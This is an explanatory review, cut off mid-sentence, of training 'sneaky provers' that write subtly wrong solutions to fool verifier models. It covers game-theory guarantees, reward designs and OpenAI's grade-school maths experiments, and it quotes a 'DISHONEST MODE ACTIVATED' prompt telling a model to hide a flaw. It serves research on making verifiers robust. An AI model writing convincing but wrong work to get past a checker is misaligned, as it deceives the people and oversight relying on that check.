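# Training models to write subtly flawed solutions for verifiers to catch

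## Planted flaws, learned flaws and natural errors

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write more mathematics, code and argument than people have time to check, so developers also train models to check that work. A *verifier* is a model that judges whether a solution, or a single step of one, is correct. A *critic* is a verifier that explains its judgment in words. Developers use verifiers to choose among several attempts at a problem, to stop a bad line of reasoning early, and to score a model's work during training. A *prover* is a model that writes a solution or argument meant to convince the verifier.

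A verifier learns from solutions labeled right or wrong, and it needs many wrong ones, because a verifier trained only on correct solutions can get a perfect record by accepting everything. Crude mistakes help little, since they only teach it to spot absurd answers. The useful examples are wrong solutions that look right, and these are scarce.

Sneaky-prover training produces subtly flawed solutions by rewarding a model for wrong work that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on that work, and the cycle repeats. The method's value depends on whether its flaws resemble the subtle mistakes models make by accident more closely than planted flaws do. It also depends on when the training collapses, meaning when it stops producing useful flaws or improving the verifier, whatever the cause.

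### Where the wrong examples come from

The obvious source of flawed solutions is *natural errors*, the mistakes a model makes while trying to be right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes the simplest way to collect them, which is to sample many solutions to school mathematics problems, some of which will be wrong. The paper trains its first verifier on this mixture of correct and incorrect solutions.

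That works where the correct answers are known, but elsewhere somebody has to find the mistake. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a critic for single steps of mathematical reasoning, points out that labeling a strong model's errors takes experts, and that the labels go stale because the next model makes different mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to look beyond natural errors, which is that many answers contain no serious flaw, so a critic learns little from them.

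A *planted flaw* is a mistake that a person, a fixed rule or a prompted model inserts on purpose, with no training on whether it fools anyone. Rules are easy to apply and give exact labels. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), templates corrupt steps of symbolic logic, for instance by confusing AND with OR or by leaving out a prerequisite. The designers then balanced the error types across 20,000 training examples so that the most common would not dominate, but the resulting mix need not match the one that models produce. Asking a model for mistakes is more flexible but less dependable. When Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the model often announced that it was making a mistake or made one that looked implausible.

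A *learned flaw* is a mistake written by a model trained on whether its mistakes go unnoticed. This model is the *sneaky prover*, which Chen and colleagues call a sneaky generator. Its counterpart, the *helpful prover*, is rewarded for correct work that the verifier accepts.

An invented example shows the difference. A shop takes 25 percent off an 80-dollar jacket, then 10 percent off the reduced price. The jacket costs 54 dollars, because 80 × 0.75 = 60 and 60 × 0.90 = 54.

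- A model that is trying to be right may add the discounts, take 35 percent off 80 and answer 52. That is a natural error, and plenty of people make it too.
- Somebody who wants to plant a flaw can take the correct solution and change the result of 80 × 0.75 from 60 to 65. The rest follows from there, and the final answer becomes 58.50.
- Nobody can name the learned flaw in advance, because it is whatever this particular verifier fails to notice. If the verifier rechecks every multiplication but reads the question carelessly, the sneaky prover will drift toward misread questions. Once the verifier has trained on those, the same trick stops paying and the prover has to find another.

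These labels describe where a mistake came from, so the same mistake could fall under any of them. A rule that adds successive discounts would plant the answer 52, and a sneaky prover might also produce 52. A reader who saw only the text could not tell which was which. Whether learned flaws resemble natural errors therefore has to be measured, because the definitions don't settle it.

Flaws that a model writes because its prompt tells it to deceive are still planted, not learned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gave Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to hard science questions and told it to argue for a wrong one to a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When the prompt also told Sonnet that its reader was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of another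 198 runs, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.307). The flaws in both sets are planted because Haiku's verdicts were never used to train Sonnet. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about how a prover trained on such verdicts would perform.

### Training toward a reward

In *reinforcement learning* for language models, the model receives a prompt, writes a complete response and gets a numerical score, the *reward* (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Training then adjusts the model so that high-reward responses become more likely. The model doesn't need examples of good responses, so a sneaky prover trained this way can find flaws that no designer thought of.

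The prover's reward depends on a solution's *convincingness* and on an *answer key*. Convincingness is the score the verifier gives the solution, whether or not it is correct. The answer key is a set of known correct answers used to label solutions right or wrong during training. In the main experiment of this kind, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, had an automatic grader compare each final answer with the key. The helpful prover was rewarded most for convincing correct solutions, and the sneaky prover for convincing incorrect ones.

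Without the key, a sneaky prover rewarded only for being convincing could simply write the correct solution to the jacket problem, which may well be the most convincing one. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also gives the sneaky side the correct answer, so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. But this kind of key covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 54 through two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct.

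Reinforcement learning will pull a model a long way from where it began if the reward points there, sometimes into text that no longer makes sense. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which grows as the model drifts from its starting point. In Lambert's account, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL term takes texts that the trained model writes and averages log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the starting model). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the trained model favors texts that the starting model would hardly ever produce. The number β sets the price of drifting. The ideal outcome of this trade-off has a simple form:

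frequency after training ∝ frequency before training × e^(reward/β)

The size of the penalty affects which flaws the prover learns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting model adds the two discounts in 20 of every 1,000 attempts at the jacket problem and writes some odder wrong solution in 1 of every 1,000. The verifier gives the common mistake a score of 0.2 and the odd one 0.9. With β = 1, the ideal sneaky prover still writes the common mistake about ten times as often as the odd one. With β = 0.1, it writes the odd one about 55 times as often as the common one. A large penalty keeps learned flaws close to the mistakes the model would have made anyway, while a small one shifts them toward mistakes the verifier misses. Kirchner and colleagues use a small penalty. Actual training may not reach this ideal, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but doesn't predict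 how often each mistake will appear.

The last term is *over-optimization*. A proxy is a score that stands in for what people really want, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define over-optimization as the regime in which raising the proxy lowers the true reward. They summarize an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which a fixed model stood in for the human judges and supplied the true reward. The true reward rose roughly with the square root of the trained model's KL distance from its starting point, then fell. More data for the proxy postpones the fall, but in the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, the distance a model can usefully move grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to build the proxy. They studied scores for human preference, so their results apply to verifiers only by analogy.

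Over-optimization is a defect in ordinary training, but sneaky-prover training depends on it, since the sneaky prover is rewarded for a gap between the verifier's score and the truth. However, the prover can produce that gap in useless ways. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare words because the scoring model happens to reward them. A verifier trained on such output learns to reject the rare words but learns nothing about discounts.

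### Forgers, tamperers and provers

The idea of training a forger against a detector comes from generative adversarial networks. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones, and compared the two to counterfeiters and police. They proved that, with unlimited capacity, the contest has a single optimum, where the forger reproduces the real data exactly and the detector can do no better than give every image a probability of one half of being real.

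That guarantee does not apply to sneaky provers. The detector in the 2014 design compares forgeries with real examples, whereas a verifier judges whether a solution is correct, not whether its errors look accidental. Only the KL penalty in the sneaky prover's reward pushes it toward natural errors. *TraceForge* (2026) applies the older design to reasoning text. Its critic learns to tell real reasoning from generated reasoning but does not judge whether the reasoning is correct.

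In other studies, people planted the flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used summaries written by a model, summaries written honestly by a person, and summaries the same person wrote with instructions to include a flaw that would be hard to detect. Other readers found the intended flaw 27 percent of the time, or 45 percent with the help of a model's critiques. McAleese and colleagues later paid contractors to insert similarly subtle flaws into computer code.

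*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced prover-verifier games on small algorithmic tasks. Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to large language models and suggested that their sneaky prover might replace tampering as a source of flawed work for training critics.

### What "closer to natural errors" can mean

Saying that one kind of artificial flaw is closer to natural errors than another can mean three things. It may mean that the artificial flaws include the same kinds of mistake in the same proportions. For example, if four in ten natural errors on discount problems come from adding percentages, so do four in ten of the artificial ones. It may mean that they are equally hard to notice, so that a given reader misses both about equally often. Or it may mean that they are equally useful for training, so that a verifier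 trained on the artificial flaws catches natural errors about as well as one trained on natural errors. People who build verifiers care most about usefulness, but the other two are easier to measure.

Wu and colleagues show that planted mistakes can closely resemble a model's natural ones and still be poor training for catching them. They fine-tuned small models on four-digit multiplication, studied the resulting mistakes, and wrote a program to plant similar ones, such as dropped carries and wrong digits. For Google's gemma-3, 10,000 draws from the program reproduced 99 percent of a sample of the model's own errors, digit for digit. They then trained the model to flag planted mistakes in its working. It flagged 83 percent of planted mistakes but only 20 percent of natural ones.

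However, planted mistakes can cover the natural ones without matching their proportions, and the details suggest that proportions matter. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the program gave the exact natural mistake a probability above 15 percent in 70 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent of cases for gemma-3. Qwen2.5's detection rate also dropped less, from 100 percent of planted mistakes to 78 percent of natural ones. With only two models, this is a hint at most. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context, because a model errs at particular points for particular reasons, whereas the program placed its mistakes at random. Their models were checking their own work, so applying the result to a separate verifier is an inference.

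How difficult a flaw is to catch or correct is a separate matter, and it depends on the reader. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) measures difficulty by having five other models diagnose and correct wrong solutions. Errors from a model trained against an adversary were harder to correct than errors from reinforcement learning without one. The comparison included no natural errors, so it only ranks ways of making flaws. The bugs that contractors planted for McAleese and colleagues were harder for people to catch than natural bugs, and different in kind.

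Unnatural examples may even be more useful than natural ones. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) trained a model to reason about audio recordings, using wrong reasoning as examples of what to avoid. Synthetic wrong reasoning worked better than the model's own. On a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, its own errors scored 0.767 and the synthetic ones 2.510. The paper's explanation is that a model's own errors teach it little that is new and may reinforce its bad habits. That explanation may not apply to a verifier that has to catch another model's errors, since those errors may be unfamiliar to it. The finding therefore counts against assuming that natural examples are always best, but it does not show that they are worse for verifiers.

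## What game theory guarantees

Game theory describes where the contest between prover and verifier would end if both sides played perfectly. Under strong assumptions, the verifier would accept no wrong solutions at that point. But the theory does not limit what kind of wrong solutions the sneaky prover would write, so it cannot show that learned flaws are subtle or natural.

### Who moves first

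Anil and colleagues designed the original game, which has one prover and a yes-or-no question. The verifier's goal is to answer correctly, while the prover always argues for yes. The two cooperate when yes is correct, but the prover has to deceive the verifier when the answer is no.

In one of their tasks, a 10-by-10 image contains a small blue or red plus sign, and the verifier has to decide whether it is blue. The verifier can process only part of the image, so it depends on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus when it was blue. When it was red, the prover sent the location of a patch that might pass for a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it. Kirchner and colleagues later split this prover into a helpful one and a sneaky one.

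The theory concerns *equilibria*, states in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player takes the other's strategy as fixed. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will choose the best reply. Anil and colleagues proved that the order of moves determines whether an equilibrium is desirable.

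If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing about the answer. Suppose the answer is yes half the time. If the prover's messages reveal the answer, the verifier can reject every false claim with certainty, which gives the prover an infinite loss under the scoring rule. The prover can limit its loss to 1 by always sending the same message, which leaves the verifier to guess. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that nobody can tell what is true.

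If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, reliable checking is an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover. In that second equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

If the verifier commits to its rule first, its best choice is always a rule that checks reliably, because the prover will exploit any weakness. The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the problem. Otherwise it can adopt "always answer yes" for a problem whose answer is yes, and it never learns to check anything.

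Anil and colleagues nevertheless trained toward Nash equilibria, because calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could look for a Nash equilibrium and then test it. The verifier could have been accurate during training only because it relied on a "tell", an irrelevant feature of the messages that happens to go with false claims. To check for this, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, and they also tried optimizing the messages directly. On both tasks, the frozen verifier still rejected all or nearly all false claims, whereas verifiers trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every one. The image result is the best of four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated during training.

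### The theorem for helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the result to their two provers. Write h(x) for the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and v(x, z) for the convincingness of a solution z, from 0 to 1. Write c(x, z) for its correctness, which is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The verifier and the helpful prover should have two properties:

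- *Completeness:* for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1. The helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its work.
- *Soundness:* for every prover s and every problem x, if c(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0. The verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover wrote it.

The verifier's loss is its average error over an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions. The loss is zero only when the verifier's score matches the correctness of every solution in the mix. A prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the convincingness v and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. The indicator q is 1 for a correct solution from the helpful prover or an incorrect one from the sneaky prover, and 0 otherwise. The reward must meet two conditions:

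- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing either is.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Under that assumption, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they form a verifier-first equilibrium with some sneaky prover.

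To prove this, start from a verifier and a helpful prover with both properties, and let the sneaky prover write any incorrect solution to each problem. The helpful prover already earns r(1, 1), the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover earns r(0, 1). It cannot do better with another wrong solution, because the verifier gives every wrong solution a score of zero, and a correct solution would earn it less. The verifier's loss is already zero. None of the three can improve, so this is an equilibrium.

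Conversely, the verifier's loss must be zero at any equilibrium, because it could always bring its loss to zero by scoring every solution correctly, whatever the provers did. Completeness could then fail in only two ways, and equilibrium rules out both. If the helpful prover wrote a wrong solution to some problem, it would earn more by switching to a correct one. If the verifier gave a correct solution less than full marks, its loss would not be zero.

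If soundness fails, some wrong solution scores above zero. The sneaky prover cannot already be writing that solution, because the verifier's loss is zero. It must be writing either a correct solution or a wrong one that scores zero. It would then earn more by switching, which is also impossible in equilibrium.

The argument assumes that a perfect verifier is available, as *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* states explicitly in its version of the proof. With such a verifier, the argument would hold just as well if all players moved at once. The order of moves matters more in Anil and colleagues' game, where the verifier may be unable to solve the problem alone.

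### A game with three solutions

As a small example, suppose the discounted jacket problem has only three solutions. The correct one gives 54 dollars, another adds the discounts and gives 52, and a third subtracts 25 and 10 dollars and gives 45. The sneaky prover receives the verifier's score for a wrong solution and −1 for the correct one. This reward meets both conditions.

| Solution | First verifier's score | Sneaky prover's reward | Retrained verifier's score | Sneaky prover's reward |
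|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (correct) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 52 (adds the discounts) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 (subtracts dollars) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first verifier doesn't catch the mistake of adding the discounts together, so the sneaky prover learns to write 52. The verifier then trains on that solution and learns to reject it. Both wrong solutions now earn 0, and the game is at equilibrium. The sneaky prover gains nothing by writing 52 instead of 45, and a solution that priced the jacket at a million dollars would also earn 0. The proof by Kirchner and colleagues depends on being able to use any wrong solution, since it builds the sneaky prover from "an arbitrary incorrect solution" to each problem.

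Training therefore pushes the prover toward convincing flaws only before equilibrium, while the verifier still has weaknesses. Even then, the sneaky prover wrote 52 only because this verifier missed it. If the verifier had caught 52 and missed 45, the prover would have written 45, the cruder mistake. The subtlety of the flaws depends on how good the verifier already is, and they look natural only if the verifier misses the same mistakes that models make by accident.

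When all wrong solutions earn the same reward, as they do at equilibrium, a KL penalty determines how often the prover writes each one, but it does not favor subtle flaws. The optimal prover writes wrong solutions in the same relative proportions as the starting model. Kirchner and colleagues start their sneaky prover from a prompt that asks for a subtle flaw, so with a perfect verifier it would return to the planted flaws it began with.

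The verifier at equilibrium may also be less useful than it sounds. *Mitigating Legibility Tax* points out that a verifier with zero loss can still misjudge some solutions. Suppose a second correct solution to the jacket problem multiplies 0.75 by 0.90 and takes 67.5 percent of 80. If the helpful prover never writes it, the verifier can reject it without increasing its loss. This is because completeness only requires the verifier to accept the helpful prover's own solutions, even though soundness requires it to reject wrong solutions from any source. If a developer used this verifier to grade a different model, it might reject correct solutions.

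### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes a prover can change its solution to one problem without changing the others. A neural network generally can't do that, because adjusting its weights for one problem affects its output on others. Kirchner and colleagues also use a single network, with different prompts, as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, so the two cannot change independently.

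A network may also fail to find a wrong solution that the verifier would accept, so training can converge while the verifier is still unsound. Outside the theorem, Kirchner and colleagues define soundness more modestly, as resistance to provers from the same model family as the helpful one. This is more realistic, but the theorem covers only a family that contains every possible function. Most of the verifiers in their experiments are also far smaller than the provers, so they may be unable to match the perfect verifier in the proof.

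The guarantees also depend on correct labels. Because the key covers only final answers, the helpful prover could, at equilibrium, write a solution with two mistakes that cancel out, and a complete verifier would have to accept it. A verifier that judged every final answer correctly and ignored the reasoning would satisfy both properties. If the key itself has the wrong answer to a problem, the sneaky prover earns its reward for solving that problem correctly, and the verifier learns to reject the right answer.

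Completeness, as Kirchner and colleagues define it, also requires a helpful prover that never fails. *Mitigating Legibility Tax* drops this requirement. In its game, a fixed model, the solver, solves the problem, and a second model, the translator, rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. The paper proves that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects all incorrect ones. This game fits real models better, since they get some problems wrong, but the proof still assumes a perfect verifier and lets the sneaky side write any wrong answer.

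Training may never reach an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of finding one efficiently with neural networks, and they approximate one by training the players in turn. The reward that worked best for them also departs from the theorem's conditions, because it gives the same penalty to every solution that scores below average, whether or not it fits the prover's role. Anil and colleagues warn that systems trained this way could behave unexpectedly if deployed before reaching equilibrium.

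Testing cannot fill this gap, because soundness must hold against every possible prover and a test covers only a few. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* acknowledges this limitation of its own tests, which tried only two strategies.

### Convergence and variety

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, offer a proof that training converges. Their sneaky prover rewrites one correct step of a mathematical solution to make it wrong, and their verifier judges single steps. As in the jacket game, the prover scores 1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and −1 for a step that is still correct. Each player's reward also includes a KL penalty and a bonus for *entropy*, which is higher the more evenly a player spreads its probability over the possible outputs.

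They first prove that an equilibrium exists, which follows because there are finitely many texts up to a given length and the players' payoffs vary continuously with their probabilities. To prove convergence, they rely on *optimistic gradient descent-ascent*, a training rule that uses the previous update to correct the current one. This dampens the circling that often occurs when two players react to each other. According to their theorem, the squared distance from the equilibrium after t updates is at most C × ρᵗ, where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1.

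The theorem requires *strong monotonicity*, which roughly means that when both players adjust at once, their combined adjustments pull them toward the equilibrium. Juneja and colleagues infer this from the penalty and the bonus, which make each player's payoff curve downward around a single best reply to any fixed opponent, but the inference is not valid in general. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y, and receive 2xy − x²/2 and 2xy − y²/2. Each player's best reply is twice the other's number. If both start at 1, they keep raising their numbers and never reach the equilibrium, where both numbers are 0. The inference holds only if the penalties are strong compared with each player's influence on the other's incentives, which the proof does not establish.

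Even where the theorem applies, it concerns idealized players that can adjust the probability of each output separately, as Juneja and colleagues note in a footnote. An equilibrium between such players may not correspond to any setting of a network's weights. Ordinary training may not find it either, and Juneja and colleagues do not claim to have found it.

They also present a proof that the penalties prevent *mode collapse*, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output. As given earlier, the best reply to a fixed verifier gives each output a probability proportional to its frequency before training multiplied by e^(reward/β). Neither factor is zero for an output that the starting model could produce, so every such output keeps some probability.

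This guarantee is far weaker than real variety. Language models normally give every text some probability, so a model that had collapsed in practice would still satisfy it. That probability can also be extremely small. *Mitigating Legibility Tax* uses β = 0.001 in training. At that value, an advantage of 1 in reward would multiply a flaw's frequency relative to its rivals by e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits. Real training stops long before that ideal, but the calculation shows how little the theorem rules out. The theorem also applies to texts rather than mistakes, so a prover could satisfy it by adding the two discounts in ten thousand different wordings, which would teach the verifier about only one error.

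### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the game of Anil and colleagues, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, examine the limits of this one-message format. Their model is the *interactive proof* from complexity theory, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The verifier may make random choices, and its probability of error must be limited but need not be zero.

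Anil and colleagues proved the guarantee for a verifier that makes no random choices and never accepts a false claim. This restricts the game to NP, the class of problems where every true claim has a short proof that the verifier can check quickly. Verifiers that ask questions and tolerate some error can handle PSPACE, which complexity theorists believe is much larger than NP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

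If only these restrictions are dropped, equilibrium and reliable checking no longer imply each other. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if its highest error rate on true claims and its highest error rate on false claims add up to less than 1. In their counterexample, a verifier accepts every true claim and accepts false ones with probability 3/8. The prover can change its messages to raise that probability to 5/8 for one false claim, but no higher. The system is therefore valid, but it is not an equilibrium because the prover gains by changing its messages. They also argue that an equilibrium can be invalid because the players' losses are averages. If one input is very common, the verifier may do best by getting it right and neglecting rare ones.

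Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy is to have the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and to have the verifier minimize the sum of its worst error on true claims and its worst error on false claims. They prove that a prover and verifier then form a valid proof system if and only if the pair is at an approximate verifier-first equilibrium.

One experiment shows why questions help. The verifier has to decide whether two graphs (networks of points and links) have the same structure. It can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to recognize matching graphs almost perfectly, while the one-message game brought no improvement.

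The equilibrium is still hard to find. A finite sample may not contain the verifier's worst errors, so developers must either hope that average performance is a good guide or train an additional adversary to choose the hardest inputs. Because the verifier moves first, correct training must also account for how the prover's best reply changes whenever the verifier does, and calculating this exactly is infeasible for large networks.

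Hammond and Adam-Day used a simpler method for their larger experiment, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier on the models' own past exchanges. The verifier had to judge whether short programs met their specifications. Allowing it to ask questions raised its accuracy by about 11 percent over a verifier trained alone, while the other formats helped less. GPT-4o mini had planted the bugs in working programs beforehand, so the provers learned to argue about flawed code but not to write it. The gain is evidence that questioning helps a verifier, but the experiment did not test how well a model can learn to write flaws.

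## Training on whole solutions: grade-school mathematics

In a 2024 experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write flawed solutions. A large prover wrote complete solutions to grade-school word problems, and a much smaller verifier judged them. Later studies reuse much of this procedure.

### One round of the game

The problems come from GSM8K, a public set of several thousand grade-school word problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 more that ChatGPT wrote, so that training would not run short of problems. They say some of the added answers may be wrong, but in a preliminary check, verifiers did about equally well whether they trained on real or synthetic problems.

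They then split the problems at random into two halves, one for training the prover and one for training the verifier. Without the split, the verifier could memorize the answers to the problems on which it scores the prover, and then reject wrong answers without reading the reasoning.

Both models belong to the GPT-4 family, and OpenAI puts the gap between them at about three orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Each round has two phases:

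1. The verifier trains on a pool of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover trains against that verifier, which no longer changes. Some of the prover's solutions then go into the pool for the next round.

In round 0 the pool holds ordinary attempts by the starting model, so the wrong ones are natural errors. In later rounds, solutions from the trained provers replace part of the pool. Each earlier round supplies an equal share, half of it correct. The size of the pool and the amount of verifier training stay the same, and both models return to their starting weights at the start of each round. Any improvement in the verifier from round 0 to round 4 must therefore come from the solutions it was trained on.

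Because of the reset, the sneaky prover cannot refine last round's tricks. It starts over against a verifier that has been trained on the solutions those tricks produced.

The verifier learns by comparing solutions to the same problem. Write V for its raw score, which can be any number, unlike the 0-to-1 score in the theory. For a correct and an incorrect solution, training minimizes

−log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)) + λV²

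where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Take the jacket problem again. If the verifier gives the 54-dollar solution a score of 1 and the 52-dollar solution a score of 0, the first term is 0.31. With the scores reversed it is 1.31. The second term, averaged over solutions, keeps scores near zero. Without it, the verifier could add any constant to all its scores for a problem and the loss would stay the same. The verifier thus learns which of several solutions looks best, and a score of 1 has no fixed meaning as a probability of being correct.

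A single prover plays both roles, and a virtual coin toss decides which prompt it gets. Under both prompts, the model must explain a problem in detail. The sneaky version adds a paragraph headed "DISHONEST MODE ACTIVATED", with instructions to "introduce a subtle flaw that changes the solution", supposedly as a study aid. The paragraph also includes an instruction not to point out the flaw and a threat of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. A model that obeyed would plant flaws in the ordinary way, so each round starts with planted flaws, and the reward then moves the model toward flaws that the current verifier misses.

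An example published by OpenAI shows how the flaws can change between rounds of training. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9, but gave five times nine as 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A verifier can catch the first mistake by redoing the multiplication, but to catch the second it has to check the solution against the question. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate how flaws can change but don't show how often this happens.

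### Three ways to reward a sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards, which differ in how much weight they give to fooling the verifier and how much to being wrong.

- *Signed relative convincingness* (SRC) compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. It subtracts the group's average score. Any solution at or below the average then earns −1. A solution above the average keeps its relative score if it fits the role, and gets that score with a minus sign if it doesn't.
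- *Correctness-gated convincingness* (CGC) pays the verifier's raw score to solutions that fit the role. All others earn −2, a number chosen to lie below the verifier's scores in practice.
- *Convincingness alone* pays the raw score to every solution and has no roles.

Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions to a problem, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1, and only the second is correct. The average score is 0.75, so the relative scores are 2.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75.

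| Solution | Verifier's score | SRC | CGC | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| B, correct | 1 | −0.25 | −2 | 1 |
| C, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D, wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

SRC and CGC both give A the highest reward, since it is wrong and the verifier scores it highly. CGC gives B, the correct solution, the lowest reward of the four, below even D, which the verifier scores lowest. The quickest way for the prover to raise its reward under CGC is therefore to stop being correct, and it can learn to be convincing later. Under SRC, the penalty for B is only 0.25, while the penalty for each of the unconvincing wrong solutions is 1, so the prover has to stay convincing while it learns to be wrong. One would expect that pressure to produce subtle flaws in otherwise good solutions.

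However, SRC is lenient only toward correct solutions that score up to 1 point above the average. If A had been the correct one, it would have received −2.25, the lowest reward in the group.

In practice, SRC worked best. With CGC, the sneaky prover soon stopped giving correct answers but became convincing more slowly. The number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to match the helpful prover's scores fell between rounds 1 and 3 and didn't start rising until round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect role separation explains the difference, but say they may not have found the best settings for CGC.

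They call the third scheme "iterative Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The prover drifts into wrong answers through over-optimization, even though nothing in the reward specifically favors them, because past a certain point some wrong text scores higher than anything correct. Each round ends when the prover's accuracy drops below 20 percent, and solutions from all stages of its decline go into the verifier's pool.

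### How hard the verifier becomes to fool

Within a round of SRC training, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions normally come to score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. In the main run, Kirchner and colleagues end the round at that point. Successive rounds get longer because the sneaky prover needs more and more steps to match the helpful prover's scores.

The sneaky prover may be slow because it shares a network with the helpful prover, whose training pushes the weights in the opposite direction. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that played only the sneaky role, one with each of the three rewards, against verifiers of several sizes from five rounds. The provers trained with the SRC and CGC rewards counted as successful once 95 percent of their solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The prover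 trained with the third reward counted as successful once its accuracy fell below 20 percent.

The attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute gave way only in round 0. After that, none of the three attackers found an exploit within 8,000 steps. One with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained open to the SRC attack and to the convincingness-only attack until round 4. (The paper's list of limitations gives the attackers' budget as 4,000 steps, not 8,000.)

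These results show that fooling the verifier became harder, which is useful even if it falls well short of soundness. The evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions according to whether robustness rose over the rounds for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, so a rise at that size is partly a result of selection. They reused the mix at other sizes without retuning it, which makes the result for the larger verifier more persuasive. The attackers also came from the same model family as the provers whose solutions the verifier was trained on, so the verifier could have learned to catch that family's flaws and still be easy for another family to fool. The researchers restrict soundness to one family on purpose, and they acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete.

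*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in models that score general chatbot answers. An attacker looks for responses that are unlike the scoring model's training data and probably poor, but that the model rates above an ordinary good answer. In each round, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs of these responses and ordinary good answers to the training data and retrained the scoring model from scratch. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. As in the OpenAI experiment, the result covers only the attack they used, and a different one might still work.

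In the other main test, *balanced best-of-n*, the verifier scores n solutions to a problem, half of them correct, and the test records how often the top-scoring solution is correct. Choosing at random would be right half the time. The balance matters because the helpful prover improves over the rounds, so an unbalanced set would get easier for reasons unrelated to the verifier. A large n makes the test harsh, because the verifier fails if it scores even one wrong solution above all the correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem from each round's helpful prover, and performance rose over the rounds.

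This test bears more directly on natural errors than the attacks do, because the wrong solutions come from a prover that was trying to be right. However, it does not show that the sneaky prover's flaws taught the verifier to catch them:

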